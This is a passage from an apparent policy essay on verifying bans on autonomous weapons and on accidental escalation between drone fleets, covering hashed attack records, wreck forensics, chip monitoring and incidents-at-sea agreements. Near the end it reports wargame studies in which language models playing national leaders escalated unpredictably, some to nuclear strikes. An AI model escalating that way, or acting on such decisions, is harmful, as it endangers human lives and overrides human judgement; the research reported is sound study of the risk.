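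Inspectors have told look-alike weapons apart before. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could distinguish them by the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with AI, for which nobody has a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

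Inspecting the software would be of limited help. The instruction to wait for an operator's approval is ordinary code, so a programmer with full access could probably find it. But armed forces would be very unlikely to grant that access, and they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. The remaining methods therefore rely on other evidence.

| Method | What it can detect | How a state could evade it | What it exposes |
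|---|---|---|---|
| Counting large weapons | Their number and type | Hiding or relabelling them, changing the software | Bases and military strength |
| Sealed attack records | Edited records, attacks with no recorded order | Staging or omitting records, using unregistered weapons | The timing of attacks and, later, selected videos |
| Study of wrecks | Parts and sometimes software needed for autonomy | Self-destruction, encryption | Little that the enemy could not already recover |
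| Challenge inspections | Undeclared stocks, factories and test sites | Delay, deletion of files | Whatever else is on the site |
| Monitoring chips and staff | Large AI projects, mass conversions | Small processors, loyal staff | Commercial and military secrets |

### Counting what inspectors can see

If states had banned all armed uncrewed aircraft, ships and vehicles, inspectors could have looked for bomb bays, weapon mounts and guns on machines with no room for a crew. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thought this would have been the best rule for both security and verification, but that it was no longer achievable because about 40 countries already had armed drones. It was probably not achievable in 2013 either, when the United States was using such drones heavily in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

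The best precedent for counting is the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited the tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each bloc could have up to 20,000 tanks, for example. The negotiators defined each category by features that an inspector could see or measure, regardless of how the owner meant to use the weapon. A tank had to weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could turn through a full circle.

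Training aircraft posed a similar problem to drones, because some could carry weapons. The treaty counted these as combat aircraft, but let states take certain models off the list by physically disabling their ability to use weapons. A drone's owner could disarm it in the same way, but removing only its autonomy would leave no visible trace.

The parties destroyed or converted more than 60,000 weapons under the treaty and carried out thousands of inspections. But before signing it, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and other weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It then claimed that three army divisions were exempt because they now belonged to the navy. NATO noticed, and Moscow gave way on the divisions in 1991. The counting rules worked until Russia stopped taking part in 2007. It withdrew from the treaty in 2023.

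Counting uncrewed weapons could have set an upper limit on cheating, because a country with 300 large armed drones cannot have 3,000 large autonomous ones. Altmann proposed that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their uncrewed weapons, as the CFE parties did for tanks. This would have been feasible for large aircraft and ships. But workshops can assemble small attack drones from commercial parts, and armies use them up within days or weeks, so any count of them would be out of date before inspectors finished it.

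### Sealed records of each attack

Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, and Altmann suggested checking how armies use their weapons instead of what the weapons can do. Under their treaty, a person would have to order every attack by an uncrewed weapon, with exceptions for systems such as ship-defence guns, and the army would have to keep evidence of the order. To reveal any later edits to the evidence, they proposed a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code that changes if the file is altered.

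SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 256-bit code, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single pixel of a video produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the video from the code, or to make a second video with the same code. An army can therefore give inspectors the code straight away, keep the video secret, and prove a year later that it has not altered the video.

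The procedure has six steps.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A tamper-proof device at the station computes the hash of this record and stores it with the time of the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
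3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time at which the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the station sends its code and time over the radio link to the glass box on the weapon. If they arrive, the weapon was in contact with that station. The order must also be earlier than the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes on regular visits or through a secure connection.
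6. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors ask for the original records of some attacks, compute the hashes again and compare them.

The necessary technology was in everyday use by 2013, and the scheme was presented to a UN advisory board on disarmament in 2014. Altmann expected the extra cost to be negligible because armies already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks. Other researchers have since proposed similar methods for nuclear arms. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes digital "passports" that would let inspectors track warheads without learning their secrets.

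A matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, so the record may have been false from the start. An army could seat a soldier at a console, show him a video and film him pressing a button while software somewhere else selected the target. Gubrud and Altmann conceded that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claimed only that their evidence would be hard to forge. The time stamps make forgery harder because the army would have to stage each scene as the attack happened.

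A genuine record can also show very poor human control. If an operator approves 50 targets in a minute, the hashes will still match. But the video would show how long the operator looked at each target, which is more than outsiders can learn about most attacks today.

Stolen codes would reveal more than the two physicists thought. The hashes would be gibberish to a thief, but the time stamps would show how often an army attacked, and perhaps which units were busiest. An army at war might therefore want to delay the downloads.

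The scheme works best for large drones that fire a missile and fly home, which were the typical armed drones of 2013. Most armed drones in Ukraine destroy themselves when they attack, along with any data stored on board. Altmann proposed that such drones send their data to the control station just before they strike, and that the station compute both hashes. But jamming often cuts the link at that point. The station would then have a record of the pilot marking a vehicle, and no record of whether the drone hit that vehicle or searched for another. Altmann acknowledged that self-destroying weapons, which now make up most of the build-up, needed more work.

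### How many records to check

Inspectors would not need to watch every video. Suppose that 5 per cent of an army's attacks break the rule and that inspectors pick records at random. Each pick has a 0.95 chance of being a lawful attack, so the chance of finding at least one violation in *n* picks is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 5 per cent of attacks break the rule, inspectors who check 60 randomly chosen records have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1 per cent do, 60 records give a 45 per cent chance, and the inspectors need about 300 to reach 95 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance is three divided by the share of violations. It hardly depends on the total number of attacks, so 300 records, which a small office could check, would be enough whether the army had carried out 100,000 attacks or ten million.

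All this assumes that the records are complete and accurate. If the army fakes convincing records for four-fifths of its illegal attacks, the share of records that show a violation falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the chance of finding one in a sample of 60 drops from 95 per cent to 45. If it fakes or omits all of them, no sample will reveal any. Random checks would catch a careless army, or a unit that broke its own government's rules, much more reliably than a government that planned to cheat.

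Honest armies lose records too. Suppose shelling and broken equipment destroy the records of 2 per cent of lawful attacks, and the army cannot produce records for the 1 per cent of attacks that were illegal. In a sample of 300 attacks, about six lawful ones and three illegal ones would then lack records, and inspectors would struggle to tell them apart.

One remedy is to start from attacks that outsiders already know about. A crater, a wreck or a video on social media proves that an attack took place, and the inspectors could ask for the matching record. The army could not know in advance which attacks would leave such traces, so omitting any record would be risky. Altmann also suggested asking for records when a swarm's behavior would have required an unrealistic number of operators. If 20 operators had supposedly directed 400 separate attacks in a minute, each would have had to choose a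 target every three seconds.

### Evidence from wrecks

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argued that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on what armies do in combat, because the weapons are too easy to make. Hobbyists have built paintball turrets that pick their own targets. A war like Ukraine's also leaves plenty of drone wrecks to examine.

A recovered drone may contain flight logs, images and video, and its parts can also help show whether it was autonomous. If it had no means of receiving commands, it almost certainly operated by itself. Investigators would first have to rule out a fibre-optic cable, since drones that use one may carry no radio link. The absence of a processor suited to AI would be strong evidence against autonomy. Finding one proves much less, because a drone may need it only to follow a target that a person has marked. The Russian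 V2U wreckage that Ukraine examined in 2025 left this doubt about what the processor was for.

Observers can also look for reactions faster than any human's, or for hundreds of drones adjusting to events together. A swarm following preprogrammed routes can look similar at first, so investigators would have to see how it responded to something unexpected.

Military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators rarely have an intact copy for comparison. Even without these obstacles, a case can remain unresolved for years. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. The public evidence still does not establish whether the drone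 chose its targets.

Investigators can study a wreck without being let in by its owner, a great advantage over other methods because it largely avoids the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. The main weakness of this evidence is that the enemy usually finds the wreck first and benefits from accusing the owner. A neutral laboratory, a published method and a documented chain of custody would have made such accusations easier to judge. Several governments could have paid for these in 2014 without a treaty or anyone else's permission.

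### Inspections on demand

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. No party has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997.

Governments have had reasons to request inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Investigators blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks after Syria had joined the convention and supposedly given up its stocks. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, a few months after international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared arsenal. But an accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence and may face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. It also loses credibility if inspectors find nothing, which was always a real possibility because chemical weapons are easy to move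 in small quantities.

The convention's routine inspections have been much more successful. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last country to finish destroying its declared stockpile, in 2023. Inspectors are evidently good at verifying a state's declarations, but governments are reluctant to send them to search for undeclared weapons.

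Software would make a challenge even less attractive. The convention lets an accused state wait up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country before giving them access to the site. Chemical residues can last that long, but an officer can delete a program in minutes. Inspectors might have more success with large test ranges. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials that would be difficult to hide. This is plausible for swarms that hunt ships across an ocean, but less so for small attack drones, whose developers can use simulators and then test new versions at the front.

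### Chips, factories and staff

AI researchers have put far more work into checking agreements about large AI models than into checking drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggested tracking the specialised chips used to train such models, because few companies make them. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

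*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what AI chips are doing. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use outside devices, one to read the traffic between chips and the other to measure things like power consumption. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spying. Each could in principle catch a violation by itself, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six. But the technical methods are probably easy to get around until engineers have done much more work on them, and some of the hardware does not exist yet.

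Baker and colleagues studied only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Those methods might suit a limit on a very large model that plans military operations. But a drone that recognises a truck needs one small processor, which manufacturers also sell for robots and security cameras, and training the recognition software takes far less computing than those projects. A treaty organisation that watched every large data centre in the world could still miss an army making its drones autonomous.

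Counting the processors that go into drones would have been more useful. Fewer than one in a hundred Ukrainian drones seem to have had AI guidance in 2025, so a sudden order for two million suitable processors would have suggested to a rival that AI guidance was about to become much more common. It would not have shown whether the drones would wait for an operator's approval before attacking.

The methods that rely on people transfer best. An army that converts 100,000 drones needs programmers, test crews, instructors and new manuals, and any of those people might talk. Baker and colleagues pointed out that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Whistleblowing is therefore a much weaker check in Russia or China than in the United States, and American negotiators would certainly have noticed the difference.

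### Agreements without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly an agreement can fail without verification. It banned a class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, expanded its secret programme soon after signing, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

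The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had by then done for nearly two decades. Many of its laboratories had a civilian cover, and a drone software company would have one too.

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections. After more than six years of talks, the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger military and commercial secrets. Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), by August 2026 the parties had provisionally agreed most of a wider text on strengthening the convention,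 but its section on verification dealt with what future discussions might cover. The working group's last session was due in December, and the Italian ambassador who had chaired the 2022 conference warned that the process could implode if that session failed.

Like the biological convention, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements in the Uppsala University dataset that Wan and colleagues studied have no oversight. They form the largest group. The others provide only for consultation, rely on the parties' own reports, or let an independent body check those reports. The researchers called the absence of oversight a political choice. Their analysis came from a two-day research event in 2026, so the categories are probably rough, but the general pattern is clear enough.

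A weapons ban can work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann pointed to the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. States have largely respected all three, probably because they lose little by doing so. Private groups can also do some of the inspectors' work. The Landmine Monitor, which campaigners run, became the mine treaty's unofficial inspectorate.

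The draft before the GGE on LAWS in Geneva in December 2025 contained no international verification. The group asked states to review their own weapons, investigate their own incidents and, if they wished, exchange their methods of legal review. This is reasonable for a text that mostly restates the laws of war, but the United States would have learned nothing from it about Chinese drones.

### How much time a discovery leaves

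Detecting a violation helps only if the other side can still respond. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how this response window changes while an agreement is in force. His model concerns two rival powers pausing development of the most advanced AI, which is a different problem from autonomous weapons, and many of its numbers are illustrative assumptions.

In his main example, the leading country is six months ahead. Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding computing power. If the country behind cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits a year, its added computing power cuts that to 8.6 months, and after two years to 5.7. The time available to react has then halved, although the gap between the declared models is the same. Monitoring that takes ten months to discover a violation would be fast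 enough at the start but too slow a year later.

Gan assumed that each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without a timely discovery, and 1 if both race. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race. If *q* is the chance of being caught, cheating is no better than complying when

3.2(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 2.5

This gives *q* = 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that level, so the countries have to pay for more monitoring. At the cost Gan assumed, monitoring stops being worthwhile once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving that cost would let the agreement last until month 31.8 of the planned 36, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting at all. If both countries also verifiably did the same safety research, cooperation would be worth more to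 them and could last until month 25.5.

These dates are not forecasts, and Gan noted that he had no evidence to guide some of the national values behind them. A 32 per cent chance of detection would also offer little reassurance, since about two out of three attempts to cheat would go undetected. Gan counted only the resources spent on monitoring and left out the military secrets it might reveal.

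The basic mechanism does apply to drones. A ban on autonomous attacks would have left piloted drones legal, so the number an army could convert would have grown every year. A breakout in 2018 might have involved thousands of drones, and one in 2026 could have involved millions. The window would also have been short from the beginning, since conversion requires a software update rather than new factories. With Gan's payoffs and costs, a one-month window would require almost seven times as much monitoring as the two countries would be willing to pay for.

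The other side could also respond quickly if it had its own software ready. Each government would so have had a strong reason to develop and test the forbidden capability as insurance, and the ban would have done little more than keep it switched off.

Sealed records do badly by this standard. Inspectors would examine them months after an attack, perhaps as much as a year. That is soon enough to expose a government that broke a humanitarian rule, and the prospect of exposure might make commanders more careful. But such late inspection would not have reassured an American or Chinese planner worried about the first night of a war over Taiwan. In peacetime there would be no attacks to record, so inspectors would learn nothing about what the other side was preparing.

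### Whether better verification would have changed minds

If doubts about verification had been the main obstacle to a treaty, governments could have made one more likely by funding research in 2013. Altmann was sceptical that they were the main obstacle, observing that officials in earlier debates had sometimes used such doubts as a pretext because it was easier than opposing arms control openly. He was also struck by how small a part verification had played in the debate over autonomous weapons.

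The major powers gave other reasons for refusing. Russia said in 2017 that there were no working weapons to discuss, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) still insisted on states' "legitimate defense interests". The United States argued in 2018 that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. According to UNA-UK, a British group that supports the UN, the five states that blocked a treaty that year also opposed a political declaration or any other new measure. Such a declaration needs no inspectors, so even perfect verification would not have met their objection.

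Some American doubts about verification were probably sincere. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" and expected Russian and Chinese promises to be empty. A government that believes this has reason to fear that it alone would obey a ban. The commission also recommended looking for technical means of verification, which suggests that its doubt was not just an excuse. But it thought that properly tested autonomous weapons could be used lawfully, and it wanted the United States to have them.

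The nuclear test ban is a rough guide to what happens when a technical objection to a treaty weakens. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because senators doubted that anyone could detect small secret explosions. The National Academies then studied the question at the government's request and reported in 2002 and 2012. Monitoring improved a great deal in the meantime, and the treaty's network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. This weakened the technical objection, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

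The history of nuclear test bans is more encouraging. In 1963 Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit testing but could not agree on how many inspections they would need to police underground tests, so they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. From 1976, seismologists from both blocs worked together in Geneva on a shared monitoring system, and they had run large international trials by the time governments began negotiating a complete ban in 1994. The negotiators therefore did not have to wait for the science, although this preparation had not persuaded anyone to stop testing.

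Governments could have set up a similar group for autonomous weapons in 2014. A few friendly armies could have fitted glass boxes to their large drones and invited outsiders to try to cheat the system. A few years earlier, Britain and Norway had similarly practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead. The cost would have been trivial for a defence ministry, and nobody would have needed Russia's consent. Yet in 2024 Altmann was still asking engineers to develop and test the boxes. Scher and Thiergart similarly complained that most methods for verifying AI agreements were still years from being ready.

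Such a group might well have produced a working system for large drones by 2020, along with better methods for examining wrecks. This is unlikely to have changed Russia's vote, and American officials would still have wanted the weapons. It could have mattered more to hesitant governments such as Britain, Japan or South Korea, which might have accepted a rule they could prove they were keeping. The engineers would probably still have been looking for a system that worked for small one-way drones when the war in Ukraine began, and both sides were soon building those by the million.

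## Accidental escalation and the early-warning arrangements that were missing

Rules for how uncrewed craft behave when they meet would have avoided much of the difficulty with verification, because the crew of a nearby ship can see what a drone does, while inspectors cannot see its software. The rules would have aimed to stop a fight that neither government had ordered, without limiting the number of weapons.

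### How an encounter could grow

The fear that autonomous weapons could cause accidental escalation is older than the Geneva talks. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) traces it to a 2004 article in which Jürgen Altmann expected that very fast action and reaction would create strong pressure to attack quickly. Scharre calls the result a "flash war".

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagined two rivals' swarms operating close together during a severe political crisis. If American and Chinese armed patrol boats met under these conditions in the Taiwan Strait, a fight could develop in five steps.

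1. One boat's software mistakes something harmless for an attack. Altmann and Sauer's examples are sun glint that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, and a simple malfunction.
2. The boat fires at once, because its programmers assumed that a boat that waits may be destroyed before it can shoot.
3. The other boat's software correctly detects incoming fire, shoots back and alerts the rest of its group. Each program is now reacting to the other. Both are secret, so nobody could test them together beforehand.
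4. The shooting spreads faster than officers can follow it. If jamming has cut the radio links, they cannot call the boats off either.
5. Each government learns that the other's boats have attacked its own, and has to guess whether anybody ordered it.

In accidental escalation, every program does what its designers intended after the first mistake. Altmann and Sauer illustrate how this can go wrong with a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times a competitor's to undercut it slightly. The competitor's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, probably because its owner did not have the book and would have had to buy one. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had set prices by hand, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, enough to take a $100 book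 to $23.7 million in 52 rounds.

The build-up makes a first mistake more likely even if the software gets no worse, so a very low error rate may not be low enough. In an invented example, two fleets have 200 encounters a day, and the software wrongly classifies one encounter in 100,000 as an attack. With 73,000 encounters a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 52 per cent. If both sides double their fleets and encounters rise fourfold, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

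The time people have to react depends on distance as well as software. Machine-gun fire crosses 500 metres in less than a second, but a subsonic anti-ship missile needs more than three minutes to fly 60 kilometres, and a fast boat takes about eight minutes to cover 10 kilometres, which is long enough for an officer to do something useful. A flash war is therefore much more plausible between opposing craft that stay very close to each other, as Altmann and Sauer assumed, than between fleets that keep their distance.

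### The stock market, a Soviet bunker and the Patriot batteries

The best-known comparison is with the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. A fund's program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic circuit breaker stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and the index regained most of the loss within half an hour.

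This is good evidence that programs can together produce a disaster that none of their owners wanted. But Altmann and Sauer point out that rival navies have no shared authority that can impose a pause on everyone, as a stock exchange does. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades afterwards, which is impossible with a sinking. In another respect the comparison exaggerates the danger, because trading programs exist to act constantly, while a patrol boat can go its entire service without firing.

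In September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate how close it was, since Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors would probably have sought confirmation from ground radars. Altmann and Sauer emphasise that there was time to check, because ballistic missiles took between 10 and 30 minutes to arrive. Two autonomous patrol boats 500 metres apart would not have that time, or an officer on watch to question a false alarm.

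Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who previously ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, also uses the Petrov case to discuss AI in early warning. Engineers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and a government that trusted it too much might remove the watch officers. But software that recognised a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks of this kind if they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He worries more about North Korea or Pakistan than about the United States.

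The 2003 shootdowns are closer to the patrol-boat example. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. A day later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for part of an enemy battery and hit it with a missile. On 2 April a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. Its commanders told the crew to ready the launchers, apparently without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired immediately. The interceptors hit a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

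In the F-16 incident, a machine misidentified an aircraft and the pilot shot back, much as in the first three steps of the imagined encounter. The exchange went no further because both sides had the same commander and could talk to each other. A mistake can also recur before an army has corrected it, as when the Hornet was lost ten days after the Tornado.

Horowitz blames the shootdowns on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. He cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system with or without a computerised aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse, missing events that it failed to point out and following its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Putting a person in charge of each decision is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, especially if that person has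 only a minute to decide.

Horowitz expects overconfidence to be worst when a technology is new and people think it works better than it does. Armies then tend to trust it too little, and eventually about the right amount. He calls this sequence notional, and some technologies skip the first stage. If the sequence is roughly right, arrangements for handling accidents would have been most useful in the first years of deployment, before anyone had much experience with the weapons.

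### Whether leaders would fight over a drone

A flash war becomes a war only if leaders treat it as one. Machines exchanging fire eventually run out of targets or ammunition, and both governments then have hours to decide what to do. Some evidence suggests that they would be cautious. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it would have killed about 150 people in response to the loss of an unmanned drone. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, and the United States protested but did not retaliate.

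Similarly, according to Lawfare, reported uses of autonomous weapons in the war in Ukraine do not appear to have provoked more escalation than remotely piloted drones have. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting with almost everything they had, so their war is a poor test of how two countries at peace would react.

Each of the reassuring cases also involved a single drone and a fairly clear account of what had happened. A dozen sunken boats and a few dead sailors on a nearby frigate would be much harder to dismiss. Leaders would not know whether the other side had ordered the attack or whether more attacks were coming. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. A government that expects to lose within hours may let lower-ranking officers decide on nuclear use, or plan to launch as soon as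 it receives a warning.

Altmann and Sauer described another way nuclear war could start. Swarms could attack missile launchers, submarines, antennas and command posts, so a government might mistake a clash between conventional drones for the start of an attempt to disarm it. It could fear this even if the attacker was not confident of success. Horowitz doubts that such an attack would work soon, because mobile launchers move while the attacker is still relaying their position, and small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. But he adds that war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat, and concedes that there is no empirical evidence to settle the argument about AI and nuclear stability.

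### Wargames and simulations

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2020, describes one with human players and imaginary autonomous forces. The players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The report also concludes that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at recognising attempts to de-escalate.

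RAND called the work exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. A single game can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how often it would happen. The organisers also had to decide how the imaginary weapons would react, and a game in which machines return fire instantly will tend to produce fast exchanges.

An experiment three years later was more carefully designed and had a less alarming result. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis games for *Algorithmic Stability* in early 2023 as a randomised trial, varying how much AI the rival great power had. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategies. Players tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools whatever they believed about the rival's technology.

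The two results are compatible. CSIS studied what people decide when they are unsure about a rival's AI, while RAND's escalation came from machines that acted before people decided anything. If both are right, leaders may behave much as they always have, but in a crisis that machines have already made worse.

In a different kind of experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in the leaders' place. Eight copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one starting with no conflict, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack. According to Stanford HAI's summary, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear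 weapons. The only model trained without human feedback performed worst.

The result depends partly on the scoring, which gave a country 4 points for posturing, 28 for a violent attack and 60 for a nuclear one, so a single nuclear attack counted as much as 15 acts of posturing. The models date from 2023 and are now of historical interest. The worst of them was a raw text predictor that nobody sold as an adviser.

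Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams facing the same choices. The models agreed with the experts on many decisions but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the instructions altered their behaviour. Most such studies lack this useful comparison with people, although the experts were also only playing a game.

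Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most discussed simulation of 2026. He had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. According to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, about three-quarters of the games included the use of battlefield nuclear weapons, and about half included threats of strategic strikes. Other news reports gave 95 per cent for battlefield use, so the exact figure is uncertain. When threatened, opponents backed down only a quarter of the time and more often escalated.

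Payne's games are better evidence about the models than about war. A model that writes a president's orders in a game risks nothing, and it has learned partly from novels and histories in which crises tend to end badly. No government is known to let such a model decide on nuclear use. The software that steers a patrol boat or recognises a truck is also a different kind of program from a language model, so Payne's results are almost no evidence about the first four steps of the encounter in the strait. They are more relevant to the fifth step, if officers ask a language model what the other side meant.

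Supporters of AI wargaming make a similar criticism. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that researchers need to calibrate AI players and run many controlled games before their results are more than anecdotes. None of these experiments used the control software of real weapons, and none could have tested two rivals' secret programs against each other. The most relevant test would require the American and Chinese navies to share their most closely guarded code.

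### What the Cold War rivals built

The United States and the Soviet Union had faced a slower version of the same problem. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a message from Nikita Khrushchev to John F. Kennedy could take most of a day to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which at first used teleprinters. During the 1967 Middle East war, Lyndon Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft crossing the Mediterranean were going to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting.

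A hotline could not have interrupted the exchange between the patrol boats, because translators and presidents take too long to communicate. It could have helped afterwards, when each government was trying to work out whether the other had ordered an attack. But a hotline only works if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

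The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea dealt with encounters between American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing, blocking and occasionally hitting each other. It required captains to keep clear of each other, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, established signals for announcing manoeuvres, and required warnings of dangerous activities on the high seas. Naval officers from both countries also met every year to review incidents, away from the publicity that might have made them defend every captain.

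The agreement limited no weapons and had no inspectors. The navies kept using it through the tensest years of the 1980s, and most accounts credit it with making serious incidents rarer. It could not settle disputes about where ships were allowed to sail. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail through Soviet waters.

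Missile launch notifications had a similarly good record. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the planned launch and impact areas. Russia said it would continue these notices even after it suspended New START in 2023. But a notice helps only if it reaches the radar operators. In January 1995 Russian operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the operators.

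In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a joint warning centre in Moscow to prevent this kind of mistake. American and Russian officers would sit together there and compare launch reports from both countries' warning systems. The two countries had already tried this for a few weeks around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado in case the millennium bug caused false alarms. Together the officers watched Russia fire short-range missiles at Chechnya.

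The Moscow centre never opened. Officials argued about taxes and about who would be liable for accidents, and the presidents lost interest as relations worsened over missile defence. The centre would not have tracked drones, so its absence did not directly make autonomous weapons more dangerous. But its failure shows that governments may not carry out a measure even when it is cheap and obviously sensible, has the support of both presidents and has been through a successful trial.

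### An agreement on autonomous incidents

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by Horowitz and Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, proposed adapting the 1972 agreement into an "international autonomous incidents agreement". The new agreement would consist of rules of behaviour, notice of deployments, and consultation, possibly with a hotline. The report also discussed the other measures in the table, which states could adopt separately.

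| Measure | What a state would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the road | Program craft to keep their distance and avoid agreed provocations | A rule that costs too much in a fight will not survive one |
| Notice of deployments | Tell rivals when autonomous craft will operate in a disputed area | Reveals where the craft are |
| Consultation and hotline | Discuss incidents between militaries, if possible while they are happening | The other side may not answer |
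| Shooting second | Declare that its craft fire only if fired upon | Software may wrongly detect an attack |
| Marking | Show a craft's degree of autonomy with paint, lights or radio signals | Easy to fake or misunderstand |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous craft out of agreed zones | Rivals disagree most about the most dangerous places |

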